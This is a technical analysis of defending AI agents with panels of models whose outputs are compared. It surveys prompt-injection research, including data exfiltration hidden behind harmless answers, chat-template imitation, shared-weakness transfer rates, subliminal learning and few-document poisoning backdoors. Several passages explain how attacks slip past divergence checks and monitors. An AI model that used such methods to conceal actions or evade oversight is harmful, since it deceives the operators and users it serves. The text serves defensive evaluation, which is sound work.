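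A defender could replace the embedding with a more careful method of comparison. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) compares several options on a related task, telling answers that a source document supports from answers that it doesn't. For the embedding methods, Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the unsupported answers and counted how many supported answers were also flagged. There were no false alarms when the unsupported answers were correct answers swapped in from other questions. When they were real mistakes by ChatGPT, the check flagged every supported answer. The average scores were 0.332 for unsupported answers and 0.302 for supported ones, and the two ranges overlapped so much that no threshold could have worked.

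A combination of entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, still flagged 57% of the good answers. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged only 7% of them, but it caught only 67% of the bad ones. Sinha estimated that embeddings set to catch the same 67% would flag about 78% of good answers, so the judge was much better at a comparable catch rate. These tests compared answers with documents, not with other models' answers, so the exact rates won't carry over to a panel, but the difference between the two kinds of bad answer probably will. An operator who tunes a threshold on obviously wrong outputs will overestimate how well it works.

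For payments, it is simpler to make the models fill in fields and compare those. The remaining risk is in what the fields leave out. If the check compares only payee, account, amount and date, it will miss a note from C telling the clerk to confirm future account changes by replying to a new address.

### Harmful actions behind a normal answer

An agent can also do harm without changing its answer. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained an instruction to send private data from the agent's context to an attacker's server. The agent sent something to the attacker in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those runs, the answer the user saw remained harmless. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

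The set-up favoured the attacker because the agent ran on one small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, with almost no protective instructions and with the private data in plain view. A stronger system might resist far more often, so the 88% figure is not a forecast for other systems. The difference between what the agent says and what it does matters more, and it doesn't depend on how often the attack works. Attackers have reason to keep the attack out of the agent's answer, and the public hijacking competition counted an attack as successful only if it was concealed from the user.

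If model C in a panel of three is such an agent, all three models could return a good summary of the page while C also sends the private data away. A comparison of response embeddings, like the one in *Ensemble Model Divergence Analysis for Adversarial Prompt Detection in Generative AI Systems*, would show three similar summaries.

The panel may even do more harm than a single model. If every model can act as it reads, and the harm lies in the action, an attack harms the company whenever it compromises at least one model. In the earlier arithmetic for three independent models, that happened with 27.1% of malicious invoices, compared with 10% for a single model. Comparing the models' answers detects none of this harm. The models should therefore only propose actions, and other software should carry them out after the comparison.

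Comparing the proposed tool calls would expose C, because its list contains a request that the other lists lack. The check must compare parameters as well as tool names, because all three models may have good reason to make web requests, and only the destination and contents distinguish C's request from the others. Some parameters, such as the body of an email, are free text, and comparing those brings back the problems of comparing meaning.

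The main drawback is false alarms from legitimate differences in method. A might look up the purchase order before the supplier's record, B might do it the other way round, and C might check the record twice. An operator can ignore the order of lookups, or ignore lookups and compare only the calls that send or change something. But these calls are hard to separate from lookups, since a request to fetch a page can also carry data out. Tolerating a few extra calls is risky too. Lan and colleagues also tried sending the secret in four separate pieces, and private data then appeared in the first request in 26% of runs, down from 97%. The split was meant to defeat filters that inspect one request at a time. It made the attack less reliable, but it also shows how ordinary a single extra request can look.

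The system can also compare the state that results from the models' actions. It gives each model its own copy of the company's records, carries out the model's proposed actions there, and compares the copies. Suppose A, B and C all propose to pay "the account on file", but C first edits the supplier's stored bank details. The payment proposals match, but C's copy of the supplier's record differs from the other two. Models that reach the same result through different actions don't raise an alarm, as long as the check ignores timestamps and reference numbers.

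This approach needs a realistic copy, and some actions can't be rehearsed safely. It also misses anything that doesn't change the records. The data theft in *Silent Egress* would leave all three copies identical unless the state included the log of outgoing requests. For an agent that handles both money and private data, a company would want to compare both the final records and the outgoing requests.

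### Comparing one model with itself

JailGuard, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, is an early check of this kind, though it uses one model instead of several. Its errors are better documented than those of any panel design. It makes eight slightly altered versions of an input, for example by inserting characters or translating the text into another language and back, and the model answers each version. Attacks tend to depend on careful wording, so a small alteration should break an attack more often than it changes the answer to an ordinary question.

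To compare the answers, JailGuard embeds them and computes the cosine similarity *S* of every pair. It then divides each answer's similarities by their total,

*Q*ᵢ(*k*) = *S*ᵢₖ / Σₘ *S*ᵢₘ

which gives a profile of how answer *i* relates to all eight answers. The difference between two profiles is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

*D*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *Q*ᵢ(*k*) ln(*Q*ᵢ(*k*) / *Q*ⱼ(*k*))

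JailGuard flags an input if any pair exceeds 0.02 for text, or 0.025 for images, or if the model refuses every version. In tests on GPT-3.5, it caught 86.1% of 4,000 text attacks and passed 86.17% of 6,000 harmless requests.

It did worse when another team rebuilt it and ran it on two models that accept images. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports that it flagged 35.3% of harmless inputs on LLaVA and 51.9% on Qwen2.5-VL, where it caught only 64.1% of attacks. The team allows that its settings may not have been the best ones. It also gives three examples of what went wrong:

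- A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, succeeded on every altered version. The answers were all similar, so JailGuard passed it.
- Another jailbreak produced a refusal to one version and, to a second, the same long refusal followed by the forbidden content. The shared opening dominated the embeddings, and the divergence stayed low.
- A harmless request to read a blurry CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, produced a different reading each time. JailGuard flagged it.

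The successful jailbreak is a small-scale version of a silent compromise, except that it involves altered inputs instead of different models. The refusal followed by forbidden content resembles the changed account digit, because a small part of the text decides the outcome and the similarity score mostly measures the rest. A panel reading a badly scanned invoice would behave much as Qwen did with the CAPTCHA.

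A simpler method than JailGuard sends the same model an unchanged prompt several times and compares the answers, which can differ because most systems choose words partly at random. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, took up to five answers per prompt from small models. More answers revealed more successful jailbreaks, with most of the gain by about the third. Because answers vary from run to run, one clean test is weak evidence that a system is safe. They also tried a detector that looks for inconsistency among the answers, which caught more than a classifier based on word frequencies but raised many false alarms. False alarms were a bigger problem on the models that resisted best, where harmful answers were rare and most of the variation was harmless.

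Running the same model several times and comparing its outputs helps least against the most reliable attacks. If an injection works on a model in 30% of runs, three independent runs will give mixed results 63% of the time, which the comparison can catch. If it works in 95% of runs, the results are mixed only 14% of the time, and the injection succeeds in all three runs 86% of the time. Running each member of a panel three times may expose an unreliable injection, but it triples the cost and adds little against a reliable one.

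### How ordinary disagreement raises the threshold

JailGuard passes 86.17% of harmless text, but when attacks are rare, most of its alarms will still be false. Suppose a company handles 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks. JailGuard would raise about 1,382 false alarms and catch eight or nine attacks, so only about one alarm in 160 would be real. If each alarm took three minutes to review, staff would spend 69 hours a day on the false ones. A panel's rates could be better or worse, but any operator with this many false alarms will raise the threshold.

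The figures below are invented, but they show the choice the operator then faces.

| Threshold | Harmless requests that score above it | False alarms per 10,000 | Checking time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12% | 1,200 | 60 hours |
| 0.15 | 5% | 500 | 25 hours |
| 0.25 | 1% | 100 | 5 hours |
| 0.40 | 0.2% | 20 | 1 hour |

A company that can spare five hours a day to review alarms will choose a threshold of 0.25. Suppose an attack moves C's answer to a distance of 0.30 from A's and B's, which are 0.05 apart. The average distance is about 0.22, so the attack passes. A threshold of 0.15 would have caught it but would also raise 400 more false alarms every day. The less time a company has for review, the higher it has to set the threshold, and the further an attack can move an answer without being caught.

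Using the largest distance instead of the average would catch this attack, since 0.30 is above 0.25. But the largest of many distances is often large even when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues found this when they varied the number of altered inputs from 2 to 32. The share of text attacks caught rose from 66% to 100%, but for most ways of altering the input, overall accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 versions and then fell. In one example, the model correctly answered which pole Antarctica is at, but in such different words that the divergence reached 0.11, more than five times the threshold. A panel of ten models has 45 pairs, any of which could produce a similar false alarm.

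How much an attacker can change the output without setting off the alarm also depends on the task. JailGuard regularly flagged harmless requests, such as one for chat group names, because a model can answer them well in many unrelated ways. A single threshold high enough to let those requests through is too loose for questions with one right answer. Setting a different threshold for each kind of request avoids this, as long as the system sorts requests by something the attacker can't influence.

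Exact comparison of payment fields has no similarity threshold to raise, but it still produces false alarms. If each of three models independently misreads a field on 1% of honest invoices, at least one does so on 2.97% of them. The company can safely remove some mismatches by stripping spaces from account numbers and putting dates into one format, and it can accept small variations in the payee's name if the account matches the one on file. Better scans would reduce the rest. A rule that ignored one wrong digit in the account number would also remove many false alarms, but it would let through the payment to 10482786.

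## Checking for injections that work on every model

Even an exact comparison of payment fields can't catch an invoice that makes all three models propose the thief's account. How often that happens depends on how easily a single text can compromise every model on the panel and get the same output from each. Many studies report that attacks "transfer" between models, but most measure a weaker effect.

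### What it can mean for an attack to transfer

| What carries over between models | What differs from model to model | Likely result in a panel |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy, such as posing as an administrator | the whole wording | some models resist the wording in the document, so the outputs differ |
| A template | a sentence or a few words | a model that needed the change may resist, so the outputs differ |
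| The exact text | what each compromised model does | the outputs differ, unless the models happen to do the same thing |
| The exact text and the resulting output | nothing | the outputs match and the check stays silent |

Only the kind of attack in the last row defeats a divergence check, because all the models in a panel read the same document and an attacker can't send each one its own version. A *universal injection* works on many models with little or no change, so the term covers both templates and exact texts. A template that has to be changed for each model can therefore count as universal and still trigger the check.

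*Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes language models trained to write injections. After practising on one set of tasks, these attackers also succeeded on other tasks, on a second benchmark, and against models they had not practised on. A fixed injection failed against both models in the second benchmark, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. The attackers' skill at writing injections carried over, but this doesn't show that any one of their injections works on every model in a panel.

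An attacker could put a different wording for each model in one document, but the wordings can interfere with each other. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, hid instructions in white text in 100 conference papers and had several models review the papers on a scale of 1 to 10. A passage telling the model to recommend acceptance raised GPT-5's average score by 0.82 points. Combining it with a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions cut the rise to 0.20. On DeepSeek-Chat, the combination worked better than either part alone and raised the average by 2.80. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had learned in training to recognise the blunt command.

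### Why compromised models give matching outputs

An injection that names one exact account, tool call or sentence, as in the invoice example, gives every model that obeys it the same thing to copy. The attacker benefits from this even without knowing how a divergence check works.

Models' outputs can differ more when the injected instruction is vaguer. In the reviewing study, the hidden texts were instructions to give a favourable review, and the three commercial models followed them to different degrees. The table gives their average scores.

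| Hidden text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-5 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 | 1.33 |
| The combined command, copied from real manuscripts | 8.94 | 9.86 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| A text refined against GPT-5 | 9.12 | 9.78 | 7.96 | 1.82 |

Suppose a conference compared these scores and raised an alarm at a gap of 2 points. Going by the averages, it would catch the combined command, which had little effect on GPT-5, but miss the refined text, which added more than 2 points to every model's score. An attack can therefore pass the comparison without making the outputs identical, as long as it shifts them all by about the same amount. The gap on an individual paper could be larger or smaller than the gap between averages.

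### The 2026 public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the hijacking competition that Gray Swan hosted. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The agent used tools such as email or shopping software in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a screen in 8.

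An attempt was one chat where a participant tried one text on one model in one scenario. The participant controlled part of a single outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. Each scenario had a harmful goal, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In 39 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the target action. In 34, a language model judged the agent's visible reply, mainly on whether it hid what had happened. When the same text worked on two models, both had therefore usually taken the same harmful action and given a harmless-looking reply, so comparing their replies or their actions would probably not have revealed the attack.

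About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, but found one on Opus in only 13. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition with a similar overall rate, in which over 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts (about 3.3%) succeeded against agents built on 22 models.

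Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, inserting text that imitates the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts. It ranked among the three best strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude models and the open-weight models alike. This is good evidence that strategies work across different models, but it doesn't show how often the same text works on more than one.

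To look for shared templates, they embedded all the successful attacks and grouped those with nearly the same wording. The largest group held 63 attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Between them, these attacks worked on 9 models and in 21 scenarios, but they can account for at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of model and scenario. The wording also varied slightly within the group. The result shows that one template can work on many models and in many scenarios, but not that any single version of it would have compromised every model in a panel.

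Dziemian and colleagues take the spread as a sign that major models share weaknesses, perhaps in their instruction-following training. This explanation is plausible, and it fits Ye and colleagues' finding that all four of their models were confused about who was speaking. Training against known attacks probably differs more between vendors, which would explain why GPT-5 resisted a command that DeepSeek obeyed.

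However, nobody in the competition tested whether changing a model's training would make attacks transfer less. Models may share other weaknesses, for instance because their chat templates are similar. The participants' habits could also explain part of the pattern. One person wrote every attack in the largest group, and someone with an attack template that works will naturally try it on other models. Dziemian and colleagues add that participants may have settled on similar attack templates because they already knew the same techniques.

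### Attacks that broke the most resistant model

The retest of 2,679 successful attacks gives more direct evidence of whether the same text works on different models. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario and ran each text once, unchanged, on every model that could handle the scenario. The *transfer rate* is the share of attacks successful on one model that also succeed on another.

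| Attacks that had broken | Number of attacks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% on Opus; over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus; 1% on Sonnet; 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that worked on the most resistant model usually had a good chance of working on any of the others, but attacks that worked on the weakest models almost never worked on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for a weak model.

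A small "canary" model is of limited use in a panel. It can reveal crude attacks that fail on the stronger models, but an attack that works on the strongest model will often make the canary take the same action.

With only 44 attacks, a rate of 44% would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, even if the attacks were independent. Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model they had originally broken, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Some of the failures to transfer were therefore probably luck, and the same text might succeed on another try.

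Several features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers asked vendors to turn off the extra filters that some of them normally apply, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also warn that participants could adapt what had worked on one model to another, which may inflate the transfer rates. The 50 most active participants were responsible for about 88% of the activity.

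### The same web page shown to six models

A benchmark can show every model the same fixed texts, so that participants can't adapt their attacks. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, did this with copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injection texts to make 630 test cases, and ran each case on six models. Each run of a case on a model counted as one attempt, which succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link to the attacker's site.

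This comes close to measuring whether the same text produces the same output, because every success is the same click. The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%).

| Model | Cases in which it clicked, out of 630 | Share of GPT-5's 80 cases that also worked on it | Share of its cases that also worked on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 90.0% | 56.2% |
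| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 81.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 78.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 88.8% | 26.0% |

Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model, also worked on the others 82.5% of the time on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable, transferred only 39.1% of the time. The pattern in the competition was similar.

Some of this asymmetry arises because the two models clicked in different numbers of cases. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both clicked in 71 cases, which is 88.8% of GPT-5's 80 but only 26.0% of DeepSeek's 273. Even if every injection that worked on GPT-5 had also worked on DeepSeek, the second figure would have been only 29.3%. A low transfer rate from a more vulnerable model to a less vulnerable one therefore doesn't show that their weaknesses are different. A more informative comparison is between the 71 shared cases and the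 35 expected if the two models clicked independently.

Much of the overlap probably came from the form of the injection. Buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 clicks and for 77.5% of clicks by all the models. In a controlled test on three of the models, buttons worked 46% to 66% of the time and links 6% to 9%. If every agent tends to click injected buttons, the agents will fail on the same injections even if they share no subtler flaw.

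Korgul and colleagues ran the full benchmark only once, but three runs of a 120-case sample differed by less than 3 percentage points. They did not study what the agents did after the click, when their outputs might have diverged. Llama's low click rate is also weak evidence that it resists injections, because Llama completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-5. A model that often fails the user's task will disagree with the rest of the panel even without an attack.

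### Injections that mostly stayed within one family

Other attacks transfer much less well. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested strings that software had optimised to make Qwen3-4B, a small open model, obey a malicious command. The strings look like gibberish to a person. They chose 20 test cases, each pairing a user's task with a malicious goal, for which some strings had worked on Qwen3-4B. They then tried those strings unchanged on seven other models, counting each run of an agent with one string as an attempt.

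| Model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Hofer and colleagues call a string "universal" if it was made for many tasks, not many models. The outputs of Qwen3-4B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have differed on nearly all the successful attacks. Comparing only Qwen models of different sizes would have been much less safe, so a buyer should not count several sizes of one model as different models.

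This is a success for mixed panels, but it tests transfer in only one direction. The strings came from a small model, and in the competition, too, attacks on weak models rarely broke the strongest ones. The search method needs access to a model's internals, so Hofer and colleagues could not use it to make strings for GPT-5 and try them on weaker models. Their transfer test also used gibberish, whereas people in the competition mostly wrote readable text.

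In a separate test of readable injections, another language model wrote new ones for each target. These succeeded in up to 45.2% of runs on Qwen3-4B and 4.7% on GPT-5. Forceful commands that posed as system overrides often worked on Qwen, but GPT-5 tended to ignore them and continue the user's task. The injections that did work on GPT-5 fitted in with that task. An attacker who practises only on a cheap open model may therefore learn the wrong approach for the other models in the panel.

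*Learning to Inject* (2026) reports tests in which suffixes developed against GPT-5-nano were used on five other models. When the malicious goal was fixed, the agents still completed the user's task about as often as they did without an attack. When the suffix had to work across different tasks and goals, they completed it less often. The fixed goal is more worrying for a panel of models, because comparing their outputs is less likely to reveal an attack that leaves the user's task intact.

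Jailbreaks show similarly mixed results. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), templates that broke one open model partly carried over to others, at a rate that depended on which model they came from. When 40 attacks developed against one open model were sent unchanged to two Claude models, they succeeded at most 16.2% of the time on average. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, so these rates may not apply to text hidden in a document.

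### Committees of model judges

The studies so far tested models one at a time. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested models that grade or compare texts, both individually and in groups. They tried four kinds of attack. Each attacked text counted as one attempt, which succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict.

| Judges | Attack success rate across the four attacks |
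|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 55.5% to 73.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 25.3% to 42.9% |
| Five mixed models | 15.3% to 26.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 10.2% to 19.3% |

These results come from a majority vote on older models, not a divergence check. The committee took the majority verdict or the median score, and needed at least 60% agreement, or five of the seven judges, to decide. A divergence check on verdicts would miss an attack only if all seven judges gave the same wrong verdict, which can't happen more often than at least five of them doing so. The 10% to 19% is therefore best read as a rough upper bound on undetected compromise in this test, and the actual rate could be much lower.

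The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. A later thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), reports that committees of five to seven judges cut the success rate of the strongest attack by 47 to 55 percentage points compared with Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus alone, seven judges cut it by about 24 points, from 42.9% to 19.3%. Three judges let 39.4% of these attacks through, so a small committee was barely better than one good model.

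Maloyan suggests that committees work because models with different architectures make different mistakes, but calls this a hypothesis. The usual mathematical argument for voting, the Condorcet jury theorem, assumes that members make errors independently and are right more than half the time. Under the strongest attack, none of the open models was right more than half the time. In preliminary experiments, committees of models from one family gave a substantially smaller benefit, though the thesis gives no figure.

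There is also reason for caution because the 2025 paper lists only five models, leaving it unclear which seven formed the largest committee, and because its transfer results differ from the competition's. In the paper, attacks from the stronger commercial models worked on open models 38.6% to 52.1% of the time, compared with 50.5% to 62.6% for attacks from other open models, so an attack that breaks a strong model isn't always the most likely to break a weak one.

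### Working out a panel's risk from pairs of models

A table of transfer rates compares two models at a time, but a panel's risk depends on how often one text compromises all its members. That frequency can't be calculated from the pairwise rates alone. Suppose 100 attacks have broken model A, and 44 of them also work on model B and 81 on model C. These counts match the lowest and highest transfer rates for the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5.

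At most 44 attacks can work on both B and C, because no more than that work on B. To find the minimum, note that 19 attacks fail on C. Even if all 19 are among the 44 that work on B, the other 25 must work on both. All three models are therefore compromised in anywhere from 25% to 44% of cases. In general, if the two transfer rates are *b* and *c*, the share *s* that works on both satisfies

max(0, *b* + *c* − 1) ≤ *s* ≤ min(*b*, *c*)

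Multiplying 44% by 81% gives 36%, which is within this range, but the multiplication is valid only if B and C resist attacks independently. If every attack that works on B also works on C, the true figure is 44%.

Attacks succeeded against Opus in 0.5% of attempts, so the range corresponds to roughly 125 to 220 silent compromises per 100,000 attempts, provided the models' outputs match. If the three models failed independently, there would be only about 4 per 100,000 (0.005 × 0.085 × 0.085), even if B and C were both as vulnerable as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is rough because the 44 retested attacks were not a random sample of the successes against Opus.

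The TRAP results allow tighter bounds on how often a panel of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all clicked in the same case. GPT-5 clicked in 80 of the 630 cases. Of those 80, Claude also clicked in 72 and Gemini in 63, so all three clicked in at least 72 + 63 − 80 = 55 cases and at most 63.

| Result for the three-model panel | Cases out of 630 | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One or two models clicked, so the check raises an alarm | 173 | 27.5% |
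| All three clicked, so the check stays silent | 55 to 63 | 8.7% to 10.0% |
| All three clicked, if the models were independent | about 5 | 0.8% |

The check would have caught about three quarters of the cases in which at least one model clicked, but most of the alarms would have been for attacks that GPT-5 resisted anyway. GPT-5 on its own clicked in only 12.7% of cases. Comparing it with models from two other vendors would have reduced undetected clicks to between 8.7% and 10.0%.

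The pairwise figures give looser bounds when more models are involved. For all six models in TRAP, the same reasoning puts the number of cases in which every model clicked between 10 and 59. If the models clicked independently, we would expect about 0.1 such cases, so even the minimum is roughly a hundred times higher. Only the results for each individual case could narrow the range, so a panel's operator should ask for those instead of a table of averages.

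The upper limit is useful even without such records. A panel can't be silently compromised more often than its most resistant member is compromised on the same attempts. Replacing that member with a more resistant model lowers the limit, but adding another weak model does not.

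## Checking for flaws in components the models share

A more resistant model helps only against attacks that rely on fooling it. An invoice also passes through software that sends it to the vendors and returns the proposals. An attacker who controls that software can change all three proposals without fooling any model.

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers can use before the defender knows of it or has a fix. A divergence check can catch a zero-day in model A alone, because only A's proposal changes. But if the flaw is in something that A, B and C all use, their proposals can change together and the check can miss it, even if the models have different brand names.

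A flaw in a component the models share can corrupt their outputs, so that a working comparison receives three matching but wrong proposals. It can also corrupt the comparison itself, which then reports a match when the proposals differ.

### Common weights and distillation

Developers often make a new model by *fine-tuning* an existing one, which means further training its *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. A hidden behaviour in the original may survive in every model built from it. In *distillation*, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Two panel members could share a base model or a teacher without the buyer knowing.

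In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was told to love cats but wrote only sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded anything that wasn't a number and trained the student on the rest. Some students then named the cat as their favourite animal.

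Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can occur between models with different bases, although it had seemed to require a common one. A common base does make the effect much stronger. They trained students on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal, and control students on numbers from unbiased models. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% of students named the animal with a higher probability than any control did, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

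Sharing a base model mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from finished text. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This method requires access to those probabilities, and the models' tokenisers must largely match, so it is more likely to pass a preference between two models from one developer than between models from rivals.

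Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights, but their model had 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues mainly used one with 7 billion.

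This is a possible common cause of failure in a panel, but not yet a demonstrated attack. The traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours, and neither team tested whether a student inherits a weakness to a particular injection. A flaw inherited this way would corrupt the models' outputs but not the comparison. Models from one family also tend to make the same mistakes, which gives a buyer a second reason not to count a model and its distilled student as separate opinions.

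### Overlapping training data

Vendors collect much of their training text from the public web, so a page that an attacker plants there could enter several vendors' training sets. This attack, called *poisoning*, can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a backdoor can remain undetected for as long as the model is in use.

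*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

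Researchers had previously mostly assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. A near-constant number is more worrying for a panel, because an attacker could plant the same few hundred pages for every vendor without knowing how much clean text each one uses.

A divergence check would catch the gibberish backdoor, because three models producing random text would each produce different text. An attack goes undetected only if its trigger leads every model to the same wrong output. Souly and colleagues came closer to this with two other backdoors. One switched a model from English to German, and the other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests. They left malicious actions by agents to later work. They also didn't test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later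 training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text did weaken the language-switching backdoor.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) planted a specific answer in models from different families. They told a teacher model to answer ordinary requests briefly and with a liking for some target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and then filtered out every visible reference to the target. In one test, they trained three student models on 20,000 examples from a Gemma 3 teacher. They asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite president, religion or the like, and counted how often it named the target.

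| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

Students trained on clean data never named either target. By the same reasoning as for transfer rates, Llama and Qwen must both have named Reagan at least 70% of the time (74% + 96% − 100%), so a panel of those two would usually have agreed on the planted answer. Adding Gemma would have exposed the planted answer in at least 94% of cases. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work that traces this transfer between model families to the meaning of the text, and distinguishes it from transfer through numbers, which does not depend on meaning.

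An outsider would struggle to do this to three vendors at once. Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data, not the number of poisoned examples. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. The attacker would need every vendor to take a large part of its fine-tuning data from the same poisoned source. Even then, cleaning the data might not help, because none of the 11 defences they tried on the dataset reliably stopped the attack, even when another model rewrote every example.

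Poisoned training data corrupts the models' outputs. It could in principle also corrupt the comparison if the check uses an embedding model trained on the same text, but neither study tested that.

### Chat templates and tokenisers

A *chat template* is a format that uses the role tags described earlier to mark where each speaker's text begins and ends. An attacker can imitate these tags inside a document so that a model treats part of the document as a message from the user or developer. If several models use similar templates, one imitation may work on all of them.

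Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested this on nine models in *ChatInject*. The table shows results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with Slack, travel bookings and bank accounts. An attempt was one run of an agent on one test case, and it succeeded if the agent carried out every step of the injected task.

| Target model | Plain injection | Injection in the format of Qwen-3's template |
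|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 27.3% |
| Grok-3 | 8.2% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2% | 10.1% |

The attack worked better when the imitated template was more similar to the target's own. Against Qwen-3, it succeeded 47.0% of the time with Kimi-K2's template, which was the most similar, and 19.2% with Grok-2's, which was the least similar. But Chang and colleagues measured similarity for only three target models. The templates of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini are secret, so their similarity to open templates is inferred from the attack's success.

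Many pairs of models showed little or no transfer. GPT-oss never obeyed an injection in GLM-4.5's format. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, Llama-4 obeyed the plain injection 50.1% of the time but those in other models' formats only 14.0% to 40.5% of the time. An unfamiliar format can apparently make an injection less effective.

The figures in the table imply that the injection in Qwen-3's format compromised all three models in a panel of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in at most 10.1% of cases, and possibly in none. If the models failed independently, the rate would be 0.9%. All three models are now old, so the rates matter less than the pattern.

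An attacker can combine several templates in a single text. Chang and colleagues also tested this, and it worked better than the plain injection on each of the three models they tried. They did not report how often one text compromised all three models in the same case.

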